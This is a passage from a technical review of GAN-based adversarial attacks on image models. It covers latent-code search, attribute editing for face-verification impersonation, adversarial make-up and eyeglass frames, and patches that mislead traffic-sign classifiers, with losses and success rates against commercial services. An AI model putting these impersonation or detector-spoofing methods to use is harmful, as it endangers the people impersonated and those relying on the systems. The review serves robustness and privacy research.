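The paper writes this as ε · m, which assumes weights of about size one. For example, suppose the code has 100 entries, the average absolute weight is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. The score then changes by 0.1 × 100 × 0.5 = 5, so an image with a score of −3, on the correct side of zero, ends at +2. By the second premise, the new image still belongs to class y, so the target model misclassifies it. With 10 entries, the change would be 0.5, and the image would stay correctly classified at −2.5.

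The fourth premise does not follow from the first, because the generator is a deep, non-linear network. A linear approximation to the generator is reasonable close to one code. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code, and v holds the classifier's pixel weights, then the weights on the code are w = Jᵀv. But the approximation may fail well before the end of a search that takes hundreds of steps. The argument makes it plausible that a short step can change the label. Only the second premise guarantees that the classifier is wrong when this happens, and no real generator satisfies that premise.

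### When the generator is at fault

If the generator draws a 9 when asked for a 4, a classifier that answers "9" is right, but the search treats its answer as a success. Song and colleagues argue that this should be the rarer case. They prove a bound for a random matrix with m inputs and n outputs whose entries are independent and no larger than K. If no input moves by more than ε, then with probability 1 − δ the average change per output is at most

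4εK · √(m(m log 2 + log(1/δ)) / n) + εKm

The bound increases with the number of inputs and decreases with the number of outputs. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs, so the generator should be more stable. When their results for an image conflict, the classifier is therefore more likely to be wrong.

Song and colleagues call their assumptions strong and say they have not proved the result for non-linear functions. Training also gives a network's slopes a structure that independent random numbers lack. The average change per pixel is a poor guide to whether the correct label has changed, since changing a few pixels can close the top of a 4 and make it a 9.

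The argument also leaves out the effect of searching. Suppose that, among the codes near a starting point, the generator produces the wrong digit for 2 in 1,000 and the classifier misclassifies a well-drawn digit for 1 in 1,000. A search that stops when the classifier's label differs from the intended digit, and is equally likely to find each such case, will stop at a generator error two times out of three. A more accurate classifier raises this proportion because it makes fewer errors of its own. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) cites evidence of this effect from an earlier study by Riccio and Tonella, in which inputs that caused errors were more likely to be invalid when the system under test was of high quality.

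Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, measured the problem directly. For each task they drew 100 random codes and kept those whose images the classifier labelled correctly. They then mutated and recombined variants of each code for up to 250 rounds, stopping at the first misclassified image. Two people judged every such image. With the larger of two step sizes, the GANs gave these results:

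| Task | Misclassified images | Accepted as valid | Valid and still the requested class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| SVHN house numbers | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| ImageNet pizzas | 99 | 86 | 44 |

On MNIST, 44% of the misclassified images were real errors by the classifier, about half the rate that Song and colleagues reported. The two studies used different GANs, searches and voting rules, so the gap has no single explanation. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs of animals and vehicles, only 7% were real errors. A smaller step did not solve the problem on MNIST, because the search then found only 8 misclassified images from 99 starting codes, 5 of which kept their label.

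Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, suggest that this happens because the generator is trained only on codes drawn at random from a normal distribution. The search moves codes in directions that raise the target model's loss, which produces codes the generator was not trained to handle. They repeated Song and colleagues' attack on ImageNet with BigGAN and misled an undefended classifier 96.8% of the time, but image quality dropped. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators, rose from 19.3 for ordinary BigGAN images to 25.4 for adversarial ones. They also saw many images that had turned into the class the attacker wanted the classifier to choose. Those images count towards the 96.8%, although the classifier labelled them correctly.

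### Training the generator once

Each search produces one image. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, instead changed the generator's weights so that almost any code would give an adversarial image. They first trained an ordinary class-conditional GAN and made a copy of its generator. They then trained the copy against the target model with the loss

αL_a + βL_d

L_a is low when the target model gives the copy's image the attacker's chosen wrong label. L_d is the distance between the copy's image and the original generator's image for the same code and class, with a little random noise added to the original's image. The copy therefore learns to mislead the target model while keeping its images close to normal pictures.

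Once trained, AT-GAN made 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, while Song and colleagues' search took at least two and a half minutes. These times exclude training the attack generator, so AT-GAN's speed matters mainly to someone who wants many images to attack one model.

Wang and colleagues tested four MNIST architectures, each with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training. AT-GAN succeeded between 90.0% and 99.9% of the time, and their own runs of the latent search succeeded between 43.6% and 87.8% of the time. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, the search did better against several of the models. They describe no human labelling of the outputs. They judged realism by inspecting samples, some of which they marked as unrealistic, and by plotting real and adversarial images together to see whether the classes stayed separate. The successes may therefore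 include images that the generator drew wrongly, so their figures are not comparable with Song and colleagues' human-checked rates.

They also offer a theorem that the adversarial images follow nearly the same distribution as the original generator's images if L_d is small enough for every code. That condition conflicts with the aim of the attack, because as L_d approaches zero, the copy's images approach the original ones, most of which a good classifier labels correctly. L_d must stay large enough for the label to change, and the theorem does not cover how natural the images look at that point.

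MNIST images made against one architecture transferred to another 65.3% of the time when the second had ordinary training, but only 17.2% to 27.9% of the time when it had adversarial training.

### From misread digits to false detections

Kotuliak and colleagues used latent search to find company logos that object detectors would misclassify as traffic signs. They generated the logos with an existing GAN and pasted them into a street scene. The detectors could recognise prohibitory, mandatory and danger signs.

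This arrangement avoids much of the labelling problem. An imperfect generator of digits can draw the wrong digit, but a badly drawn logo is still not a traffic sign, unless it happens to resemble one. The remaining risk is that it looks artificial. When Kotuliak and colleagues optimised for detection alone, the logos became visibly worse, because the codes had drifted away from the standard normal distribution that the GAN was trained on. They added a penalty based on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entries in the code:

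log(1/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/2 − 1/2

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. Doubling the spread to σ = 2 raises it to about 0.81. With this term, the adversarial logos looked to the researchers much like the GAN's ordinary output. But the check is loose, because a code can have the right mean and spread and still contain a few extreme entries.

They also shifted, resized, blurred and brightened or darkened the logo at random during the search. Within 2,000 steps, the search succeeded in 67% and 76% of attempts against two accurate detectors, but in only 5% against a faster, less accurate one. Logos made to fool one of the accurate detectors also fooled the other 51% to 64% of the time.

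For a physical test, they printed nine logos on ordinary paper, 20 centimetres square, and photographed them from six positions. The two accurate detectors mistook the logos made to fool them for signs in 34 of 36 cases. Two ordinary logos, included as controls, caused no detections, but two are too few to show how often these detectors would mistake an ordinary logo for a sign.

### What later work kept

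Software testers still use latent search to find classifier errors, as Maryam and colleagues did, and attackers later applied it to patches. Researchers who wanted larger and more varied images replaced the GAN with a diffusion model. Dai and colleagues, whose own attack guides a diffusion model, used the auxiliary classifier GAN only for MNIST because it performed poorly on ImageNet. *VENOM* (2025) and *NatADiff* (2025) also use diffusion models. *SCOOTER* found that many papers on unrestricted examples use automated image scores instead of human raters, or do not evaluate image quality at all.

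## Changing an attribute of a real photograph

An attacker who has to submit a photograph of a particular person or street cannot use a face or scene invented by a generator. An attribute-editing generator takes a real photograph x and a list of attributes a, such as "eyeglasses" or "pale skin", and returns an edited photograph G(x, a). The output should match the input if the list describes the photograph accurately, and if one entry is different, only that feature should change.

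Few datasets contain two photographs of the same person that differ only in whether the person is wearing glasses, so the generator has to learn from unpaired portraits with attribute labels. In a Fader Network, an encoder compresses the photograph into a code, and a decoder rebuilds it from the code and the attribute list. A discriminator is trained to predict the attributes from the code alone, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. Once the code contains no information about the glasses, the decoder has to get it from the list, so changing the list adds or removes them. A Fader Network is closely related to a GAN but isn't strictly one, because its discriminator examines codes instead of images. AttGAN is a GAN, and it does not require the code to be free of attribute information. During training, a classifier checks that the output has the requested attributes, and a reconstruction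 loss is used to preserve everything else.

The labels only mark an attribute as present or absent, but the trained generator accepts any value in between, so each attribute works like a slider.

### Optimising the attribute values

Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, let the attacker move these sliders and nothing else. For a photograph whose correct class is i, the attacker adjusts a to minimise

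max(0, f(G(x, a))ᵢ − maxₜ≠ᵢ f(G(x, a))ₜ)

The first score is the target model's score for the correct class, and the second is its highest score for any other class. The loss is the amount by which the first exceeds the second, and it reaches 0 when they are equal. The formula in the paper reverses the two scores, which would make the loss 0 before the attack began. As in latent search, both networks stay fixed. A 256 by 256 pixel photograph has 196,608 colour values, but this attacker controls only one to six numbers.

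To keep the images valid, Joshi and colleagues limited each attribute value to between −3 and 3 for Fader Networks and between −1 and 1 for AttGAN. The wider range extends well past 0 (absent) and 1 (present), so it permits exaggerated features.

Their main target was a classifier that sorted CelebA portraits into male and female. They attacked it with 500 test photographs and compared the result with a simple control, which tried ten random settings of the same sliders and kept the most damaging one. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

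| Generator | Attributes | Accuracy after optimisation | Accuracy after ten random tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, one attribute | Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader, three attributes | Eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Three Faders in series | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
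| | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that changing more attributes makes the attack stronger. The Fader results mostly support this, as do their results on a second classifier, which judged age. Changing a single attribute left that classifier's accuracy between 48% and 70%, and changing three left it between 7% and 28%.

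The exceptions probably reflect the search method, since an ideal attacker could leave an extra slider alone and do no worse. Yet three Faders in series did worse than the nose-shape Fader alone, perhaps because each network redraws the face and loses some detail. With five AttGAN attributes, ten random tries fooled the classifier far more often than the optimiser did. Edits that misled the classifier therefore existed for about two thirds of the photographs, and gradient descent missed many of them.

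These figures were not checked against human labels. Adding glasses does not change whether people see a man or a woman, but adding a moustache or changing the nose might, and then the classifier's new answer could be correct. Joshi and colleagues also show severely distorted edited faces that the classifier still labelled correctly.

Their comparison with pixel attacks is hard to interpret. They gave those attacks an L∞ limit of 1.74, the largest change their own edits made to any pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. An attacker could replace most of the photograph within that limit. Projected gradient descent still left the classifier 26.2% accurate, which suggests a weak run of the attack rather than a strong classifier. Another standard pixel attack, by Carlini and Wagner, reduced accuracy to 0%.

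For the effect of the number of attributes, k, they offer a theorem about a much simpler case. A linear classifier separates two round clouds of data points, and the attacker may move each point only within a k-dimensional subspace. The share of points that the attacker can get misclassified is at most

exp(−(m − k·c·ε)² / 2σ²)

Here m measures how well the classifier's direction matches the true difference between the classes, σ is the spread of each cloud, ε is the limit on the change to any input value, and c depends on the subspace. The bound holds while k·c·ε is no larger than m. With m = 3, σ = 1 and c·ε = 0.2, the bound rises from about 2% for one attribute to about 20% for six. This is an upper bound on the attacker's success, so its rise allows for stronger attacks but doesn't prove that they exist.

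### Mixing inside the generator

*SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacks face verification, which is a harder task. A verification system converts each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding and accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. The attacker wants the system to match a photograph of one person to a different person of the attacker's choice. Each attack used StarGAN, another attribute editor, to change one of 17 attributes, mostly expressions and hair colours.

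They compared two ways of making the edit adversarial. Attribute mixing blends the old attribute list c with the new list c′ and gives the blend to the generator:

c* = α · c + (1 − α) · c′

The attacker can adjust only α, a single number between 0 and 1. Feature-map mixing happens halfway through the generator. The encoder E turns the photograph and an attribute list into a feature map, a large block of numbers from which the decoder draws the output. The attacker runs the encoder once with each list and blends the two feature maps:

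f* = β ⊙ E(x, c) + (1 − β) ⊙ E(x, c′)

β has a separate value between 0 and 1 for every number in the map. Suppose the edit turns black hair blonde, so that the "blonde" entry goes from 0 to 1. With α = 0.3, attribute mixing gives 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and the whole picture moves 70% of the way towards the edit. For feature-map mixing, take three numbers from the map:

| | Original | Edited | β | Mixed |
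|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 2.2 |
| Second | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 × (−1.0) + 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The first number moves a tenth of the way, and the second moves three quarters of the way. The third can't move because the edit did not affect it.

The attacker chooses β to minimise

L = max(κ, d(x*, x_target)) + λ · L_smooth(β)

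where d is the distance between the two embeddings and κ is the distance at which the system accepts a match. Once d falls to κ, moving closer earns nothing. L_smooth adds up the squared differences between values of β at neighbouring positions, much as total variation does for the pixels of a patch.

Using 1,280 people from CelebA, Qiu and colleagues set the target models to accept one pair of strangers in 1,000 as the same person. Attribute mixing succeeded on at most 0.31% of photographs against any model, while feature-map mixing succeeded almost every time. When they tightened the threshold to one pair in 10,000, feature-map mixing's average success rate over the 17 attributes fell to 76.6% against one model. Opening the mouth or arching the eyebrows worked less than half the time, while changing skin tone or adding glasses worked more often.

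Transfer depended heavily on how close a match the attacker aimed for. Images made against that model misled a similar one 10.8% of the time when the one-in-1,000 threshold was used for both making and testing. Images made at the stricter threshold succeeded 86.2% of the time when tested at the looser one, but almost never when tested at the stricter one. For commercial services, the team therefore aimed for a very close match on its own model. The images then passed as the chosen stranger 67.7% of the time on Face++ and 36.5% on AliYun, compared with 2.0% and 0.5% for the unedited photographs.

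The method also works on street scenes, where the attributes are a map of which object occupies each part of the image. The attacker adds a car to the map beside a pedestrian, and the generator draws it. The target is a segmentation model, which assigns an object class to every pixel. In one example the model no longer marked the pedestrian, who was still plainly visible, and in another it labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian. Qiu and colleagues give no success rate for these scenes.

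### Is the visible edit what misleads the model?

Feature-map mixing may not really be semantic, because ordinary StarGAN edits, such as making hair blonde, hardly ever made a face match a stranger's. Even when the attacker could pick the best of the 17 attributes for each photograph, these edits succeeded at most 0.31% of the time. The error comes from the pattern of values in β, as Qiu and colleagues themselves conclude from this control.

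That pattern can vary a great deal. In the street-scene version, β has 1,024 channels of 16 by 16 values, or 262,144 numbers, which is more than the 196,608 in the 256 by 256 pixel image it controls. The smoothness term compares neighbouring positions within a channel, so it doesn't stop one channel from differing sharply from the next.

The attacker is still limited in what they can hide, because every number in the feature map has to stay between its original and edited values. This tends to confine the changes to the regions that the edit affects. Qiu and colleagues also tested a cruder combination, editing the attribute with StarGAN and then adding an ordinary pixel perturbation. It reached 47.5% on Face++, about 20 points below feature-map mixing.

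Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, a paper on defending face recognition, suggest using JPEG compression to test whether an attack relies on fine detail. Compression discards fine detail but preserves attributes such as blonde hair, so an attack that fails after compression probably relied on fine detail. They found that DiffPrivate, an attack built on a diffusion model, failed in this way. They designed their own attack, BoundStyle, to change only the latent code of a StyleGAN3 generator. Qiu and colleagues had earlier tried JPEG compression, blurring and fewer colour levels, and their images survived these better than images with ordinary pixel perturbations did.

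The hidden pattern is therefore probably coarser than pixel noise, but people may still be unable to name it. In a survey, 77 participants saw an original and an altered photograph for two seconds and chose the one that looked more reasonable. They chose the closest-matching SemanticAdv images 39.1% of the time and ordinary perturbed images 30.3% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%.

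The slider attack of Joshi and colleagues can more fairly be called "semantic", because its six numbers cannot encode a detailed pattern. But it only had to push a face across the boundary between two classes, which is far easier than matching it to one particular stranger.

### Make-up for impersonation and for privacy

Make-up is a useful disguise for an attacker because people wear it anyway. *Adv-Makeup* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains a generator to draw eye shadow that makes a face-recognition model match one person to another. The generator receives only the area around the eyes, and a discriminator compares its output with real made-up eyes. Other losses blend the edges into the skin and match the style of the rest of the photograph. The attack loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the model's embeddings of the made-up face and the target face, so minimising it makes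 the two embeddings more similar.

To improve transfer, they trained the generator against three face-recognition models, holding one out in each round. They made a trial update to improve the attack on the other two, tested the result on the third, and used both results to make the real update. Against a fourth, unseen model, the attack succeeded 23.3% to 63.7% of the time on a set of high-quality portraits, but only 6.0% to 22.0% of the time on ordinary web photographs. The hold-out procedure added half a percentage point to three points to these figures. The success threshold was loose enough to accept one in 100 pairs of strangers as a match.

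For a physical test, 20 people wore the eye shadow as temporary tattoos. It worked better against Face++ and Microsoft's service than adversarial spectacles or a sticker on a hat.

*Protecting Facial Privacy* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of edit to protect privacy. Companies can scan social networks and identify people from their photographs, so a user might alter a picture before posting it. The paper's AMT-GAN copies the make-up from a reference photograph onto the user's face. Make-up GANs usually learn with a cycle-consistency loss, which requires that removing the new make-up restore the original photograph. The adversarial pattern interferes with this restoration by misleading the generator when it processes its own output, so Hu and colleagues added a network that removes the pattern before the restoration step.

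On one set of celebrity portraits, AMT-GAN succeeded against four unseen models 77.0%, 35.1%, 16.6% and 50.7% of the time. The rates for unaltered photographs ranged from 1.1% to 12.7%. TIP-IM, an earlier privacy method that adds pixel perturbations, had a higher success rate than AMT-GAN on two of the four models. Its images scored worse on Fréchet inception distance but were closer to the originals pixel by pixel.

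These percentages measure impersonation. Hu and colleagues count a success when the system accepts the photograph as a chosen other person. A user who wants privacy needs the photograph to stop matching their other photographs. Impersonation doesn't guarantee this, because one embedding can lie within the matching threshold of two people. A tracker whose database doesn't contain the chosen person might still identify the user.

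*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) directly tests whether make-up can hide people from face recognition. A make-up artist applied the computed make-up to each participant, and a face-recognition system then identified them in 1.22% of the video frames in which it detected a face. The rate was 47.57% without make-up and 33.73% with random make-up, so most of the effect came from the choice of make-up.

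Using make-up for privacy also suits some users better than others. AMT-GAN works better on photographs of women, which Hu and colleagues attribute to an imbalance in the training data. *PrivacyGAN* (2023) adds that some people may not want to appear in make-up, and that AMT-GAN may not process a photograph if the face is unclear. *DiffAM* (2024) has the same privacy goal but uses a diffusion model.

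### Several attributes at once

Jia, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Adv-Attribute*, returned to impersonation with a StyleGAN editor and five attributes: smiling, eyeglasses, moustache, blurriness and pale skin. Each attribute corresponds to a direction in the latent space, a vector of 512 numbers. The attack adds these directions to the photograph's code, along with a small adversarial change to each:

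x̂ = G(w + Σ(vᵢ + nᵢ))

Here w is the code of the original photograph, vᵢ is the direction for attribute i, and nᵢ is the change to that direction. A small network for each attribute computes nᵢ from the difference between a recognition model's representations of the attacker's face and the victim's. Each training step updates the network for the attribute that currently helps the attack most. One loss measures how well the face matches the victim's, and a stealth loss keeps vᵢ + nᵢ close to vᵢ. The algorithm adjusts the balance between the two losses during training.

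Jia and colleagues trained each attack on two models and tested it on a third:

| Attack | IR152 | MobileFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 8.5% | 13.9% | 5.8% |
| Adv-Makeup | 15.1% | 19.0% | 8.8% |
| Adv-Attribute | 46.3% | 49.9% | 31.9% |

Choosing the attribute adaptively added at most 2.2 points to the last row, and rebalancing the losses added less than one, so most of the advantage must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the StyleGAN editor. SemanticAdv's scores here are low compared with its 67.7% on Face++, but the images in that test were made to match the victim much more closely than the service required. Rankings like this one also tend to favour the method of whoever runs the comparison. A year later, *Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* (2023) reported that a generated patch on part of the face transferred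 better than either SemanticAdv or Adv-Attribute.

The five changes together contain 2,560 numbers, far more than the sliders of Joshi and colleagues. The stealth loss penalizes drift away from the named attributes, but Jia and colleagues acknowledge that nothing strictly guarantees that the changes stay close to them. They judged naturalness by image statistics and inspection, without a survey. They also warn that attackers could use the method against existing systems.

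### Using only the target model's decisions

All these attacks need gradients from either the target or a substitute, but a real service may return only its decision. HopSkipJump, a pixel-based attack for this situation, starts from an image that already gets the answer the attacker wants and moves it towards the original photograph for as long as the answer holds. At the boundary where the answer changes, it tries many small random steps. It averages these steps, reversing the ones that lose the wanted answer, to estimate the direction that leads away from the boundary. It moves the image in that direction, then towards the original again.

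*Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) introduced Latent-HSJA, which runs this procedure on the latent codes of StyleGAN2. GAN inversion finds the original photograph's code, z₀. The attack then searches for the code z closest to z₀ for which the service returns the attacker's desired result on the generated image G(z). It needs fewer than 20,000 queries.

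If the attack runs out of queries early, the final image may be a blend of the attacker and the victim, and a system that recognises the victim in it is not clearly wrong. The Latent-HSJA paper calls for a better way to evaluate such images.

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, May 2026) makes three criticisms of Latent-HSJA. Inversion loses fine texture and can alter the content, so the image already differs from the original photograph before the attack begins. The latent code has far fewer dimensions than the image, so the search has few directions available and often stalls. A generator trained on faces does not work for other subjects.

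Their remedy is to take only the difference between two generated images and add it to the untouched photograph:

x_adv = x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀)

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.55 in the photograph, but the generator reproduces it as 0.50. If the attack's new code raises the generated value to 0.53, Latent-HSJA would submit 0.53. The new method adds the change of 0.03 to the photograph's value and submits 0.58. When the new code z equals the original code z₀, the two generated images cancel, and the result is exactly the original photograph. To avoid being limited to one domain, the researchers replaced the face GAN with an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, which also worked on photographs of places and faces.

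Khine and colleagues call the difference a chord and say that it expands the search from k dimensions, where k is the length of the code, to as many as 2k. Their theorem shows that the set of chords between all pairs of generated images has at most 2k dimensions. But an attack on a given photograph fixes z₀ and varies only z, so it still searches at most k dimensions. The improvement more likely comes from starting at the real photograph instead of a flawed copy.

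After 5,000 queries, the altered images scored above 0.99 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. In targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier, the perturbation was about a sixth of the size that the best earlier methods needed. People probably couldn't name a change that small, so the results look more like small perturbations than semantic edits. The method fixes the reconstruction errors, but it gives up the constraint that made latent search attractive, because x₀ + G(z) − G(z₀) is no longer an image that the generator can produce.

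## Training a generator to produce patches

Latent-HSJA can use nearly 20,000 queries on one photograph and must repeat the search for each new one. Training the generator's weights, as AT-GAN does for whole images, avoids this repetition. Several patch methods adopted AdvGAN's set-up, which trains a generator against both a discriminator and the target model.

### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, designed AdvGAN for perturbations that cover the whole image. The generator takes a photograph x and returns a perturbation G(x). The altered photograph, x + G(x), then goes to both of the other networks. The discriminator tries to tell it from unaltered photographs, and the target model classifies it. The full objective is

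L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv is low when the target model gives the label the attacker wants, and L_GAN is the ordinary GAN objective. L_hinge is max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c), which is zero unless the L2 norm of the perturbation exceeds a chosen limit c. Training updates the generator and the discriminator but not the target model.

AdvGAN followed earlier networks that output perturbations. According to the 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, it differs from one of them, P-ATN, by adding a discriminator. Xiao and colleagues tested the discriminator's effect on MNIST, limiting every perturbation to 0.3 per pixel. AdvGAN succeeded 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator's loss term and 86.2% with a loss similar to that of an earlier perturbation network.

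This result is odd because requiring realism can only rule out attacks, not strengthen the strongest possible one. The discriminator may have made the generator easier to train, or the weights on the loss terms may have suited the full loss better.

The test of realism is less informative. Xiao and colleagues showed 50 online workers pairs of ImageNet-style photographs, one original and one altered, and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But the perturbations could change each pixel value by at most 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps in an 8-bit image if the values run from 0 to 1. Changes that small are hard to see whether or not the generator was trained with a discriminator.

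AdvGAN made 1,000 images in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and over three hours for a method that optimised each image separately. AdvGAN's time excludes training the generator.

An attacker who can only query the target model can train a substitute to imitate its outputs, a technique known as distillation. When Xiao and colleagues trained the substitute on ordinary images alone, the attack succeeded between 10.3% and 87.3% of the time, depending on the target. They then alternated between updating the generator against the substitute and retraining the substitute on the target's outputs for the newly generated images. Success rose to between 78.5% and 94.0%, presumably because the substitute now imitated the target on adversarial images as well as ordinary ones.

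### Printed eyeglass frames

*Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif and his co-authors, optimised spectacle frames pixel by pixel. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) trained a generator instead, because they had failed to write a formula for "inconspicuous". They had tried gradually shifting a plain colour and evolving symmetrical or repeating patterns. These approaches had limited success or failed completely, and real frames need not be symmetrical anyway. A discriminator avoids the problem because it needs only examples of real frames.

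They collected 26,520 images with 430 search queries and used a small classifier to keep the 8,340 that showed glasses on a white background. Because frames of different shapes are hard to align with a face, they transferred each pattern onto one fixed frame shape, twice per image, which gave 16,680 training images. They also printed and photographed a chart of every possible colour to find the ones their printer could not reproduce, and replaced those.

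The generator turns 25 numbers into a 64 by 176 pixel picture of a pair of frames. Training has two stages. In the first, an ordinary GAN learns to draw realistic frames. In the second, the generator also has to mislead a face-recognition network when the frames are placed on a photograph. Two gradients pull on its weights in this stage: g_real, which makes the frames more realistic, and g_attack, which makes them more misleading. The procedure rescales the longer gradient to the length of the shorter one and combines them:

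κ · g_real + (1 − κ) · g_attack

Suppose g_real has length 10 and g_attack has length 2. Without rescaling, the realism gradient would dominate the update. After rescaling, both have length 2, and κ alone sets the balance. Sharif and colleagues chose κ = 0.25, which gave the attack three quarters of the weight. They stopped training once the frames fooled the network, or after at most one pass through the training images, because longer training produced conspicuous frames.

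Any glasses might confuse a face-recognition system, so as a control they also measured how often ordinary generated frames, made before the second stage, misled the same networks. At first, one network trained to recognise 143 people failed to recognise the wearer 26.87% of the time. The researchers suspected that its training photographs showed some of those people only without glasses, so they retrained all four networks on photographs with generated frames added. Afterwards, ordinary frames prevented recognition 3% to 5% of the time on two of the networks and 14% and 22% on the other two. The frames made the wearer match a particular stranger in about 1% of attempts or fewer.

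The adversarial frames succeeded in impersonation about 70% of the time on average, compared with 31% for earlier work. The effect of wearing ordinary frames therefore explains almost none of the impersonation, although it could explain some of the failures to recognise the wearer.

For the physical tests, Sharif and colleagues trained the networks to recognise members of the research group as well as celebrities, so that the members could wear the printed frames. The new frames were more robust than the earlier ones, including to changes in lighting. In a user study, participants could distinguish real designs from patterns made with smoothness rules or limits on pixel changes, and the generator's frames were less conspicuous. Sharif and colleagues also found that relatively few pairs of frames were enough to fool the networks in many contexts, so an attacker need not print a new pair for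 every wearer.

### PS-GAN

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, applied the three-network arrangement to stickers on traffic signs. Many real signs carry scrawls, so a patch that resembles one should attract little attention. A round of training goes as follows:

1. The attacker takes a photograph x and a seed patch s, such as a picture of a sign and a hand-drawn doodle.
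2. The generator turns the seed into a patch G(s) of the same size.
3. A heat map chooses where on the photograph the patch goes.
4. The attacker pastes the patch there, which gives the patched image x′.
5. The discriminator compares x′ with clean photographs, and the target model classifies x′.

The generator is a U-Net, a network that compresses an image and then expands it. Direct links carry fine detail from each compressing layer to the matching expanding layer, so the output can keep the lines of the doodle.

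The heat map comes from Grad-CAM, a method for showing which parts of an image a classifier relied on. A convolutional classifier computes many feature maps, each of which responds to some pattern at each position. Grad-CAM gives feature map k a weight αₖ, which is the average gradient of the class score with respect to the values in that map. The heat at a position is then

max(0, Σ αₖ · Aₖ)

where Aₖ is the value of map k at that position. Suppose one map responds to red rims and has a weight of 0.6, while another responds to sky and has a weight of −0.2. On the sign's rim, where the two maps have values of 2 and 0, the heat is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. In the sky, with values of 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, so the heat is 0. The patch goes where the heat is high.

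Liu and colleagues checked this choice by training the attack at each of 64 fixed positions and measuring how much the patch had to differ from its seed to succeed half the time. In the example they show, the positions that needed the least distortion matched the hottest parts of the map.

The generator and discriminator then train on

L_GAN + λ · L_patch + γ · L_adv

L_patch is the distance between G(s) and the seed, so minimising it keeps the doodle recognisable. L_adv is the log of the probability that the target model gives the correct label. The generator tries to lower this probability without aiming for a particular wrong label, so the attack is untargeted.

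L_GAN and L_patch partly conflict. The discriminator's real examples are clean signs, so it could in principle detect every patched sign by finding a doodle. The patch would have to blend completely into the sign to fool it every time, but L_patch requires the doodle to stay. Sharif and colleagues avoided this conflict because their discriminator compared generated frames with real ones. PS-GAN could have done the same by using photographs of signs with graffiti as its real examples. Liu and colleagues report no version without the discriminator, so its contribution to their patches is unknown.

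They tested the method on German traffic signs with doodles as seeds, and on four ImageNet classes (monkeys, dining tables, dogs and cats) with apples, oranges and baseballs as seeds. Each patch was 16 by 16 pixels in a 128 by 128 pixel image, about 1.5% of the area. The target models' accuracy was:

| | Traffic signs | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 89.5% | 87.6% |
| Unaltered seed patch | 85.6% | 67.6% |
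| Adversarial patch | 12.5% | 25.0% |

On the ImageNet classes, an ordinary picture of fruit or a baseball lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 points. The adversarial patch lowered it by 62.6 points, so about a third of the drop needed no adversarial training. The ordinary picture covers something the classifier relied on and introduces another object. On the traffic signs, the doodles alone account for only 3.9 points of the 77-point drop. Without this control, researchers would attribute the whole drop to the generator in both cases.

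PS-GAN's patches lowered accuracy even further when Liu and colleagues let them depart more from their seeds, at an obvious cost in appearance.

The test on a real sign did not include plain doodles as a control. Liu and colleagues photographed one "Speed Limit 20" sign 64 times, from five angles and three distances, and the classifier was right 86.7% of the time. When they stuck on four printed patches made from doodles of aircraft carriers and photographed the sign again, accuracy fell to 17.2%. The digital results suggest that plain doodles would have done little harm, but printed doodles on a real sign could behave differently. The test also covered only one sign.

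PS-GAN took about 0.1 seconds to make a patch, compared with 61 to 82 seconds for the methods of Brown and colleagues and Karmon and colleagues. The comparison leaves out PS-GAN's 250 rounds of training. It also favours PS-GAN because the patches of Brown and colleagues are universal, so an attacker needs to make only one.

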